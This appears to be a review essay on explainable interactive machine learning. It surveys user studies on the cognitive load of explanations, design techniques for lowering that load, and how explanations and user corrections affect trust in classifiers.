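A partial explanation may be tiring because the reader has to infer what it leaves out. Someone who sees four decision trees but no overview has to work out what the trees are for. People who saw the trees, with or without the overview, averaged about seven expressions of uncertainty or requests for more detail each, compared with about three for people who didn't see the trees.

Simplifying too far also caused difficulties. Kulesza and colleagues report that very low soundness made the explanations more mentally demanding, even though the group that saw them had the best overall balance of benefit and cost. One participant couldn't understand why the program kept mentioning only loudness.

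The balance is only a rough measure of cost, because a group can score well by expecting large benefits. Those benefits were also hypothetical. One question asked whether the effort would be worthwhile if the recommendations improved, but participants could not correct the program and find out.

People may not use everything in an explanation, even a complete one. All 17 participants at some point assumed the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had the list of features in front of them. They consulted the sheets about particular songs and artists far more than the general ones.

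### Does learning how a system works pay off?

A user might accept more effort at the start if it gave her more control later. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested this in *Tell Me More?* (2012) with AuPair, an internet radio program that 62 people used over five days. Participants could rate songs, say what was wrong with a choice, or tell the program to prefer or avoid music that matched a description.

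Every participant had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how the program chose music, including how it used descriptions of artists to find similar ones. This could help because a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steers the program better than a common one such as "oldies".

The longer lesson improved people's understanding. The group that took it scored significantly higher on six questions about how to get the program to do something, both immediately and on the fifth day. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so people evidently didn't learn how the program worked just by using it. But they did become more confident. In the group with only the basic lesson, average certainty about how the program worked rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the other group's 5.3.

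The evidence that this understanding gave people more control is weak. The group with the longer lesson was not significantly more satisfied with the music. People who understood the program better at the end were no more likely to be satisfied, or to think that adjusting it had been worth the effort.

Kulesza and colleagues did find that people whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to consider the effort worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers. Those who improved most also tended to spend less time with the program and, among people who had taken the longer lesson, to make more adjustments. The researchers interpret this as more efficient debugging. But they ran nine tests of this kind, so one of these modest results could easily have arisen by chance. People may also have learned more because they enjoyed adjusting the program.

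The longer lesson may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who took it and for 16 of the other 32, although the difference between those proportions falls just short of statistical significance.

The researchers had expected the extra information to increase workload. Earlier research had found that explaining a program's decisions during use made correcting it more demanding and more frustrating. NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, but participants answered the questionnaire on the fifth day, when they may have been thinking more about the radio than about the lesson. As in the EluciDebug experiment, a moderate difference could also easily go undetected in groups of this size.

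### Explaining every item during training

AuPair's users learned about its reasoning once, before they started using it. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied explanations that appear with every item while a person trains a classifier.

The classifier used census details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. It chose the people it was least certain about, asked for the right answer and retrained after each reply. Thirty-six crowd workers took part, 12 in each of three groups:

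- The label-only group saw a person's details and judged the income.
- The prediction group also saw the classifier's answer and said whether it was correct.
- The explanation group saw the answer with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Another bar showed the base chance, which leaned towards the lower income because most people earn less than $80,000.

Participants first practised on 20 people whose incomes the researchers then revealed, and they could consult income statistics throughout. Next, they trained two classifiers, in random order, by answering 20 questions for each. The early classifier had learned from two examples and began at 50% to 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. The late classifier had learned from about 200 correct answers and began at about 80%.

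Explanations did not improve the classifier. After 20 answers, the early classifier was 64.0% accurate in the explanation group, 64.2% in the prediction group and 67.0% in the label-only group, and the differences were not significant. The late classifier barely changed in any group. By that stage the questions covered only difficult cases, and people answered just 54% to 59% of them correctly.

Participants rated their workload by answering two NASA-TLX questions on a five-point scale. For the early classifier, the average was about 2.1 in the label-only group, 2.7 in the prediction group and 3.0 in the explanation group. The late classifier showed a similar pattern. Much of the increase therefore appeared when people saw predictions without explanations.

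Compared with labelling alone, explanations significantly increased workload only for people who knew something about AI. Ghai and colleagues suggest that these people may have examined the explanations more carefully. If so, a low workload rating from someone who knew less about AI could mean that they hardly read the explanations. The explanation group also had to rate every explanation, so some of their extra work came from giving those ratings.

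Anchoring happens when an initial answer pulls a person's own judgement towards it. People who had done well in practice labelled more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. With explanations, people who had done badly in practice were less accurate and accepted wrong predictions more often. An explanation can apparently make a bad answer more convincing to someone who doesn't know enough to question it. The evidence is thin because these comparisons split groups of 12 in half, and the researchers found no significant harm to the resulting classifiers.

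Explanations helped people tell the early classifier from the late one, but predictions alone did not. People who saw explanations rated their trust at 2.4 out of 5 on average for the early classifier and 3.0 for the late one, while those who saw only labels trusted both about equally (3.1 and 3.0). Seeing the difference could save a user time by helping her decide when to stop training. People who knew nothing about AI placed especially high trust in the classifiers they had trained without explanations, but there were only 11 such people across the three groups.

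**Need for cognition** is psychologists' term for how much a person tends to engage in demanding thought. Explanations lowered satisfaction among people with a low need for cognition but not among others. People with a low need for cognition also generally reported a higher workload, except in the prediction group, where participants only had to accept or reject an answer.

Participants could also comment on what they saw. In the prediction group, most comments concerned the person's job. The explanation group discussed a wider range of features and wrote 258 comments on the explanations, about 142 of which contained usable feedback. In 81 of these, participants wanted a feature to count for more or less. In another 28, they wanted to remove a feature, reverse its effect or add a new one, often because they were surprised that something like gender or divorce counted at all. Twelve comments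 compared the importance of several features, and ten described how features should work together. For example, working hours should matter less in farming.

Participants usually mentioned only one feature per comment and rarely said how much to change it. In six comments, they expressed confusion about how the classifier combined its evidence. In one of these, a participant who had apparently overlooked the base chance complained that everything pointed to a high income when the classifier had predicted a low one. Participants in the EluciDebug experiment similarly overlooked the size of the folders.

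Participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones, so a program could learn something from a rating even without a detailed correction.

### When explanations make the work easier

In two larger studies, people reported less mental effort with explanations than without them. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg-cooking machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The machine had six settings, including the egg's mass and the altitude. A program suggested values using Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, models the results and uses the model to choose what to try next. Some suggestions were slightly wrong, and participants had up to five attempts at each egg to correct them.

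Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. The explanations identified which settings to change and roughly what values to try. Each person saw them as a chart, as rules or in ordinary sentences.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort (0–100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 49.3 | 41.6 |

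Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but frustration fell significantly only for people who saw rules. There were no significant differences between the three formats, and the overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly.

That overall score may hide an improvement. Participants' ratings of their own performance rose by 17 points, on a scale where higher is better. Unless the researchers reversed that scale before averaging, the rise would count as extra load and cancel most of the reductions in the other ratings.

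The eggs with explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to stop people reusing their answers, but participants could still have got better at using the controls. A fairer comparison would have given half of them the explanations first.

In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) compared five types of explanation, shown in random order. The analysis covered 246 medical students who judged from chest X-rays whether patients had COVID-19, helped by a neural network that was 96% accurate on its validation images. Each student judged one X-ray with each type of explanation and one without any, then rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

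| What the explanation showed | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 49% | 73 s |
| How the network works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 s |
| What change would alter the answer | 5 | 65% | 50 s |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 s |
| Why the network did not choose the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 s |
| Which area of the X-ray mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 s |

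Every type of explanation reduced effort, but some reduced it much more than others. The students found local explanations of why the network had or hadn't chosen an answer the easiest to use, and the global explanation among the hardest. Each type came with only two possible X-rays, one healthy and one infected, so differences between the pictures may have contributed to this variation, although a physician had reviewed whether the tasks were equally difficult.

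Low effort is not always good, because quick answers could reflect over-reliance on the network, as Herm warns. Herm did not test whether students could detect a wrong recommendation. The highlighted area that helped them agree with the network when it was correct might also have led them to agree when it was wrong.

### Why the findings conflict

Whether an explanation saves the reader work or adds to it depends largely on how hard the task is without one. Without an explanation, the medical students were guessing and the egg cooks had to search through several settings at once, so it replaced some of their work. The crowd workers judging incomes could do their task without an explanation, so it gave them something extra to read and rate. In the EluciDebug experiment, the saved work and the extra reading may have cancelled out.

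The studies also used explanations for different purposes. Following good advice can save effort for someone cooking an egg or classifying an X-ray, but someone debugging a classifier has to consider whether its reasoning is wrong, and she saves nothing by accepting a mistake. Of the three studies, the income study is the closest to debugging, and it is the one in which average workload rose.

The difference in purpose may also explain why global explanations did badly in Herm's study while the fullest explanations did well in the music study. A medical student judging one X-ray had little use for a general account of the network. The music listeners had to explain how the program worked. A person correcting a classifier needs some of the same knowledge to predict how her change will affect other items.

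Most of these studies also ended before the benefits of a correction could outweigh the effort. The aliens' rules changed with every question, and the crowd workers never used the classifiers they had trained. The fan who removes "Friday" reads the explanation once and benefits whenever another message contains the word. AuPair's users had five days to benefit from what they learned, but they might have found the lesson more worthwhile if they had kept the radio for a year.

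## Which design choices lower that cost?

EluciDebug limited users' effort with a short word list, an undo button and arrows that showed the effect of each change. But the short word list lowered accuracy for people who only labelled messages. Other researchers have looked for ways to save effort with less loss of accuracy, by simplifying the model more selectively or by changing what people see of the model and when they see it.

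### Counting what the reader has to take in

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, worked with models that predict house prices from 12 features, such as the local student–teacher ratio. A linear model gives each feature a single number, so one bar chart can show the whole model. But it assumes that each extra student per teacher changes the price by the same amount. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

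Price = starting value + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

The curves usually make a GAM more accurate, but users have to read a separate line graph for every feature. COGAM keeps curves for the features that need them, uses single numbers for features with a nearly linear effect, and leaves out the least useful features.

To compare how hard these charts are to read, Abdul and colleagues count visual chunks, the stretches of a curve between its turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They chose this unit because earlier research had found that people take longer to read a graph when its trend reverses. The single numbers appear as "lollipops", dots on stalks in one shared chart. The total load is:

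Load = chunks in the curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

The researchers timed 305 people as they studied one of 27 charts, and from these times estimated α as 1.83 and β as 0.686. A chart with one two-chunk curve and three straight-line graphs would have a load of 2 + 3 × 1.83, or about 7.5. Replacing the three straight lines with lollipops would reduce the load to 2 + 3 × 0.686, or about 4.1.

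The published weights probably overstate that reduction. In the formula fitted to the reading times, the coefficients are 0.039 for a chunk, 0.071 for a straight-line graph and 0.048 for a lollipop. Dividing by the chunk coefficient gives roughly the published α for straight-line graphs, but a β of about 1.23 for lollipops. With that β, the load falls only to 5.7, though lollipops still add less load than straight-line graphs.

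The timings also provide little evidence that turning points slow people down. Charts with more curves nearly always had more chunks, so the two effects are hard to separate. With the number of curves held constant, charts with more chunks had slightly shorter reading times.

COGAM does not minimise this load during training. As with an ordinary GAM, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for sharp bends:

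Σ (actual price − predicted price)² + λ Σ ∫ f″(t)² dt

A larger λ gives smoother curves and usually a less accurate model. COGAM trains many models with different combinations of curved, straight and omitted features, then counts the load of each. To avoid trying every combination, it omits features starting with the least informative about the price, and straightens features starting with those whose relationship with the price is closest to a line. The designer then chooses a model with an acceptable load and accuracy.

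How well these choices work depends on the data. On two of four datasets, some mixed models were about as accurate as the GAM and had a load as low as the linear model's. On another, reducing the load also reduced accuracy.

For their main user study, Abdul and colleagues picked a mixed model from one of the favourable datasets. They report 398 participants, although the three group sizes add up to 381. Each person studied one model's chart, knowing it would disappear, and then drew the relationships from memory. People read the mixed model's chart about as quickly as the linear model's, and they read it faster and remembered it better than the GAM's. Ratings of mental effort averaged 5.8 out of 7 and didn't differ significantly. The paper is inconsistent about which chart people found easiest to understand.

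The order changed when participants got their charts back and had to work out how a change in one feature would affect the price. The GAM group gave the most accurate answers and the linear group the least accurate, with the mixed group in between. People can read the answer off a curve, but they have to calculate it from a lollipop. One person with the mixed chart complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math". People correcting a classifier have to answer this kind of question too, so the chart that is quickest to read may not be the easiest for them to use.

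Even the simplest chart may be too hard for many people. Only about a fifth of the 1,858 people who attempted the study by Abdul and colleagues passed its graph-reading test. The researchers conclude that most lay users could not interpret chart-based explanations effectively, and suggest plain text as an alternative.

### Revealing detail in stages

A designer can also leave the model unchanged and use progressive disclosure, which shows the reader part of an explanation and lets her open the rest when she wants it. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this on explanations of a system's training data, such as where the data came from and what they contain. For the hockey and baseball program, a summary might show that it learned from ten newsgroup messages, and a detailed version might add who wrote them and when.

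*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations, each with and without progressive disclosure, in a study of 32 participants. Detailed explanations increased cognitive load, but people preferred them and felt they understood the system better. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, although people felt they learned more with it. This may be because the load was only moderate to begin with, averaging 3.5 out of 7 for detailed explanations.

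A page on Anik's portfolio website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a more favourable account, but the published paper's abstract contradicts it on both load and preference and is the safer source. The page describes an interaction in which staging helped much more with detailed explanations than with summaries. It says that people who opened the detailed version in stages wrote the best critiques of the system and reported about as much load as those who read summaries, and that people preferred the summaries. It also describes assigning each person to one of the four versions, which would leave about eight people per version, too few to establish an interaction with any confidence.

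These results resemble those of the 2013 music study, in which the fullest explanation did better than its designers had expected. The new results don't show that people understood the detailed explanations as well as they felt they did. Anik and Bunt used the accuracy of people's critiques to gauge understanding, but they consider this a limited measure because different readers drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that participants overlooked some parts of the detailed explanations. Staging could encourage this, since a reader can easily leave a section closed.

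### Sending users to the likely mistakes

A user has to find a classifier's mistakes before she can correct them. If a program misfiles 30 of 200 messages, she will read nearly seven messages, on average, for each mistake she finds. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, treated this as test selection, which in software engineering means choosing the cases most likely to expose a fault. Programmers can often run thousands of tests automatically, but here every test takes some of the user's time, because only she knows where her mail belongs.

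Groce and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which messages to show first:

- **Low confidence:** messages whose predicted folder the program is least sure about.
- **Unfamiliarity:** messages whose words are least like those in the training messages.
- **Missing clues:** messages that contain the fewest of the 20 words with the highest information gain.

They first tested these methods without users, on three collections of text that people had already sorted. They trained two types of classifier on each collection and selected between five and 25 items at a time. All three methods found mistakes at a higher rate than random selection, and selecting for low confidence did best in five of the six combinations of classifier and collection. One classifier misfiled 3.5% of all news stories but 63% of those selected for low confidence.

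The researchers also simulated what people might do without help, such as checking typical examples of each category or items full of informative words. These approaches usually did no better than choosing items at random, because even a poor classifier tends to classify such items correctly.

In the user study, 48 people used all four versions of the program for ten minutes each. With each version, they looked for mistakes in a different set of 200 newsgroup messages, about 30 of which were misfiled.

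| | No guidance | Low confidence | Unfamiliarity | Missing clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found | 6.5 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Helpfulness (out of 7) | 2.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

People found significantly more mistakes with each type of guidance than without it. However, the guided versions also had the advantage of copying each user's right-or-wrong marks to similar messages with the same predicted topic. People made about 55 judgements per session, which together with the automatic marks covered 117 of the 200 messages.

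The automatic ticks were right 92% of the time, but ticking every message would have been right 85% of the time, because that was the classifier's accuracy. Of the roughly 55 automatic ticks in a session, about four would have been on misfiled messages, and a user who skipped ticked messages would miss those errors. Only 19% of the automatic crosses were right, but there were just seven per session, so they wasted little time.

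People in the study found more mistakes in the same time, but the study doesn't show that the work felt easier. Groce and colleagues report only one result from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which is how successful people felt.

Finding mistakes also did little to repair the classifier. Training on the messages people had judged raised accuracy by 3% on average. In a different study that Groce and colleagues cite, people spent ten minutes naming about 32 words or phrases that belonged to a topic, and accuracy rose by 5%. Groce and colleagues recommend using test selection to find a problem and correcting the program's features to fix it.

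### When the program is confidently wrong

Showing the least certain predictions first can leave high-confidence mistakes unnoticed. In the user study, one message was a question about the Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier filed it under computers with high confidence. Only nine of the 24 people who had this message in the low-confidence version found the mistake. The missing-clues version gave the message top priority because it contained none of the 20 informative words, and 19 of 23 people found the mistake there.

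That is only one message, but the tests without users showed a similar weakness. Selecting low-confidence items became useless for finding mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence. Selecting unfamiliar items still beat random selection in three of the six combinations, no matter how high the researchers set the confidence threshold. Groce and colleagues suggest combining the methods.

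Confident mistakes cause a further problem when a program both chooses which items to ask about and explains its predictions for them, as in explanatory interactive learning. Suppose the only hockey messages a program has learned from are match reports, and it confidently files messages about buying skates under baseball. It asks the user only about match reports it finds difficult and gradually gets better at them. She sees a run of correct answers with sensible explanations and concludes that the program works, although it still misfiles every message about skates. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this narrative bias.

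Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the user choose the items. The program first builds a simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a set of clusters, that imitates the classifier as closely as possible. For each cluster, the user sees a typical item, a description and the predicted category. She looks for a part of this summary that seems wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it. The program then retrains and updates the summary. In the email program, a cluster labeled "baseball" that contains messages about skates would reveal the mistake.

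Popordanoska and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, with 100 red points in 25 small groups scattered among 941 blue ones. The classifier started with five examples, so it had no examples from most of the red groups. Ordinary active learning kept requesting labels for points around the groups it had already found, whereas guided learning led the simulated user to groups it had missed.

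The simulated user had a large advantage over a person because it knew which points the classifier had got wrong. Even the careless version, which chose a cluster at random, picked a misclassified point from that cluster. A real user would have only the summary, which had just ten clusters and so could not show all 25 red groups separately. A person might easily have overlooked some of them.

Guided learning also takes more effort per correction, since the user has to understand a summary of the whole model and then find an example herself. Popordanoska and colleagues accept the extra effort because they consider global explanations necessary for avoiding narrative bias. They suggest reducing it by summarising only the region the user cares about, or by showing the summary only at certain times, such as when her recent answers have hardly changed the model. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*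 (2020), a later paper on the method, proposes adding search tools and letting users zoom in on unclear regions.

### Pairing explanations to prevent misreading

The effort of reading an explanation is wasted if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) studied the conclusions people draw about things an explanation doesn't cover. Its 200 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw explanations of simple models that predicted a person's risk of disease.

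Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of its two statements. For example, a feature-importance chart showed how much each measurement counted overall, but not whether a high value raised or lowered the predicted risk. So participants could not infer from it that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the risk.

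| Type of explanation | What it shows | Correct about what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How the prediction changes as two features vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | How much each feature counts overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | Its equation or decision tree | 50% |

People did worse on the statements they could not judge from the explanation. Even with counterfactuals, which worked best here, only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. With feature importance and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were also significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

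Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also especially easy to misread. Counterfactuals were hard to understand and led to fewer unsupported conclusions than the other types. But people found the model itself just as hard to understand, and the main analysis found no significant difference between how often they misread it and how often they misread the two easier types.

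*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, proposes pairing each explanation with another that covers its most likely misreading. For example, a model predicts that someone is at risk of a heart attack, and an explanation shows cholesterol as the biggest factor. The person may assume that lowering cholesterol alone would change the prediction. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change it. Shown alone, the counterfactual could mislead them into thinking that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the first explanation corrects this.

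A similar pair could help someone debugging the email program. In the word cloud for a misfiled message, "Friday" is the largest hockey word, so she expects the message to move once she removes "Friday". A counterfactual beside the cloud might show her that the message would move only if she also removed "team".

The proposal sets four criteria for the second explanation. It should add something new, give a broader or more detailed view, avoid repeating the first, and share enough with it for the reader to connect them. The paper expresses the balance as a formula:

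Information gain = information in the second explanation − information the two share

The overlap between two explanations should be small but not zero. A counterfactual and a set of decision rules overlap too much, because both show which feature values lead to which outcome. A counterfactual about one person and a ranking of features across everyone overlap too little.

Designers don't yet have a standard way to calculate these quantities. The paper suggests basing them on, for example, the number of features or new concepts in an explanation, but gives no procedure for measuring what two explanations share. It also leaves user tests to future work, including tests of whether pairs prevent more misunderstandings than simply stating each explanation's limits. Pairs also give people more to read, and people who saw two kinds of explanation in the EXMOS study reported a higher workload.

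### Letting users ask questions

A program that answers questions can show the user only what she asks about. The 2009 email prototype accepted only nine fixed questions, but a language model can accept a question in any wording and adapt its answer to the message.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups clearly over-relied on the system, accepting its advice when they should not have. Over-reliance was worse when agents based on large language models made the conversation more sophisticated. The researchers suggest that both interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, believing they understood the system better than they did.

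*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments also found benefits, including faster answers to questions about a model. It warns that a language model's fluency could strengthen people's illusion of understanding while weakening their actual understanding. Language models have improved considerably since the 2025 experiment, but a more capable model may also be better at making a bad prediction sound reasonable.

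An experiment can reveal over-reliance only if some predictions are wrong. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* therefore studies situations in which people have to identify and compensate for a model's errors.

A conversation also depends on the user knowing what to ask. Most people in the EluciDebug experiment overlooked the effect of folder size even with a graph of it on the screen. They would have had even less reason to ask about it without the graph, so a conversational program needs a way to present such information without being asked.

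## How do explanations and corrections affect trust in the system?

The people who questioned a model through a conversation trusted it more, but they also accepted its bad advice, so more trust is not always an improvement. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system if it is right and doubt it if it is wrong. If the hockey and baseball program misfiles one message in a hundred, a user who checks every message wastes her time, but if it misfiles one in four, a user who checks none will lose a lot of mail.

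Researchers usually measure trust by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably." The answers can show that an explanation or a chance to correct the program raised trust. Researchers have to compare the answers, or people's behaviour, with the program's actual accuracy to find out whether trust became better calibrated.

### Explanations with and without a chance to reply

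Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran two experiments with 180 crowd workers each, using hockey and baseball messages like those in the EluciDebug study. Participants imagined that they were sorting their boss's inbox and deciding whether a program could help. In the first experiment, the program learned from 16 messages and was 76.5% accurate. In the second, it learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

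Each person reviewed 20 messages with the program's predictions. The weak program got five wrong and the strong one two. Half the participants saw explanations that highlighted three words in each message. A third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the category, and a third named the three most useful words in each message. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the program would learn from it after the last message. Participants therefore rated the program before they could see any effect of their feedback.

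The table shows how many agreed, at least slightly, that they would feel frustrated using the program and that they would trust it.

| Explanation | Feedback | Weak: frustrated | Weak: trust | Strong: frustrated | Strong: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 50% | 57% | 7% | 90% |
| No | Category | 27% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
| No | Words | 23% | 77% | 20% | 63% |
| Yes | None | 73% | 30% | 23% | 73% |
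| Yes | Category | 62% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Yes | Words | 48% | 45% | 10% | 83% |

With the weak program, explanations significantly increased frustration and lowered trust, while both kinds of feedback did the reverse. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated, as Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted. They had also expected explanations to raise frustration more among people who couldn't give feedback, but found no significant evidence of this. Explanations raised frustration by 23 to 35 percentage points with or without feedback.

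Participants' comments suggest that the explanations drew attention to the program's poor reasoning. One person complained that the program often didn't highlight the best words. The paper reports that 81% of people with explanations judged the weak program not good enough, compared with 26% of those without. But those figures don't match the paper's overall figure of 40%, since the two groups were the same size.

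The highlighting may also have made the program's reasoning look worse than it was. The researchers chose which words to highlight by subtracting a word's probability in one sport from its probability in the other, whereas naive Bayes relies on the ratio. Suppose a common word makes up 5% of the words in hockey messages and 4% in baseball messages, while "goalie" makes up 0.5% and 0.1%. The common word has the larger difference, so the program would highlight it first, although "goalie" is much stronger evidence. The method could also highlight words that counted against the program's prediction. A better explanation of the same classifier might have caused less frustration.

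With the strong program, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on trust by itself, but their combination did. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the program significantly less than people who had neither task nor explanation (63% versus 90%). Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without explaining the program. That advice is plausible, but it depends on the comparison with people who named words and did see explanations (83%), and the researchers don't report a significant difference between those two groups. Being asked to improve a program that seems to work may be enough to make people wonder what is wrong with it.

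### Expecting the program to fix itself

Smith-Renner and colleagues suspected that users would expect a program that could explain its mistakes to change in response to them, as people often do. To test this, they showed participants a message that the weak program had misfiled earlier and asked where it would file the message now. Among people who had given feedback, 82% expected the right answer, as did 53% of the 60 people who had given none.

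People were not answering at random, even though 53% is close to chance with only two categories, because almost nobody expected the program to misfile a message it had previously filed correctly. Explanations didn't seem to encourage the belief that the program would correct itself. Among people who gave no feedback, 43% of those with explanations expected it to, compared with 63% of those without.

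Seventeen of the 60 participants wrote that the program would learn by itself. One expected that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it, and apply it". Only eight recognised that the program had nothing to learn from. One participant in the experiment with the strong program wrote that "the machine gains consciousness".

The procedure may have contributed to the misunderstanding, because every participant told the researchers the right category for each message, to show that they knew it, and some may have assumed that the program would receive those answers. The expectation is reasonable for some products, since many recommendation services learn from clicks without asking for corrections. But a user who expects this of an email program may wait for the program to drop "Friday" instead of making the correction.

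Among people who gave feedback, those who named words were the most optimistic. With the weak program, 76% of them expected it to do better on new messages, compared with 59% of those who corrected categories. Their optimism was justified, because applying each person's feedback later raised average accuracy to 86% with the words and 84% with the categories. The strong program improved by only about one percentage point, yet people who had named words for it also expected significantly more improvement than the others did.

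### When correcting errors lowers trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that correcting a program lowered people's trust in it, even when the program improved. The researchers had expected people to respond to the program as they would to a human leader. Research on human teams has found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their suggestions, and less if the leader ignores them.

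Their 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. The researchers had drawn boxes around the faces and put mistakes in 18 photographs, but led the workers to believe that a program had drawn the boxes. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group only said whether each photograph was marked correctly, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers.

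Over the three rounds, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people in each group, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The people who corrected boxes trusted the program significantly less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether the accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The differences were modest, and correcting boxes accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

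Participants noticed the change in accuracy, generally rating the improving program as having improved more than the declining one. Correcting boxes did not significantly affect these ratings. But the direction of change had no significant effect on trust. Participants were about as willing to trust a program that had just been 70% accurate as one that had just been 90% accurate. If they were thinking about how the program would perform next, their trust was poorly calibrated.

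Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to correct them. A person could approve a good prediction quickly, but repairing a bad one took time. People may also have resented the work, since they couldn't skip it. The effect might be different in the many real programs that let users decide when a mistake is worth correcting.

### Did the follow-up confirm it?

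The people who corrected boxes in the 2020 study also believed that the program was learning from them, so either correcting boxes or holding that belief could have lowered their trust. The same researchers tried to separate these two possible causes in the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). Some participants corrected boxes, and others only marked photographs as right or wrong. The researchers told half of each group that the program was learning. The program's accuracy stayed at 80%.

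The belief had no significant effect on any measure. The results for correcting boxes differ from those of 2020:

| Effect of correcting boxes on | 2020 (153 people) | 2026 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.050) |
| Perceived change in the program | No significant difference | More negative (p < 0.05) |

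In the 2026 paper's new image experiment, correcting objective errors had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The only significant difference was in perceived change, a measure that had shown no significant difference in 2020. The abstract nevertheless states that correcting errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". That describes the 2020 results, since the image experiment had no version in which the program improved.

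These results don't refute the original finding, because the new experiment was smaller and its result for estimated accuracy was close to the usual threshold. They don't independently support it either, because two of the four groups consisted of people from the 2020 experiment. An entirely new experiment would have been a much better test.

In the other two experiments, a naive Bayes classifier decided whether text passages came from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its decision. The researchers had reversed the effect of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence of history. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the predicted subject and rated the highlighted words, and a third also chose better words. The program again stayed 80% accurate and did not learn from the feedback.

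Feedback had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words in either experiment, one with 144 crowd workers and the other with 94 computing students. However, people in every group thought the program became more accurate as they went on, even though it didn't change. The students saw the passages in varied orders, so the order alone can't explain this. In the image experiment, by contrast, people thought the program got worse, though it didn't change either.

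### Does it matter whether the error is objective?

The 2026 paper proposes that these differences come from the kind of correction users make. A face is either in a photograph or not, so someone who corrects a box is fixing an obvious mistake. But there is no single right list of five words, so someone who chooses them may feel that they are teaching the program their own way of thinking.

Consistent with this account, *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) found that letting people give feedback to a content-moderation program increased their trust by giving them a greater sense of control. The 676 participants judged a program that classified posts involving hate speech or suicidal thoughts, a task that often requires interpretation. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, people who added their own terms to the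 program's word list trusted it as much as they trusted a human editor.

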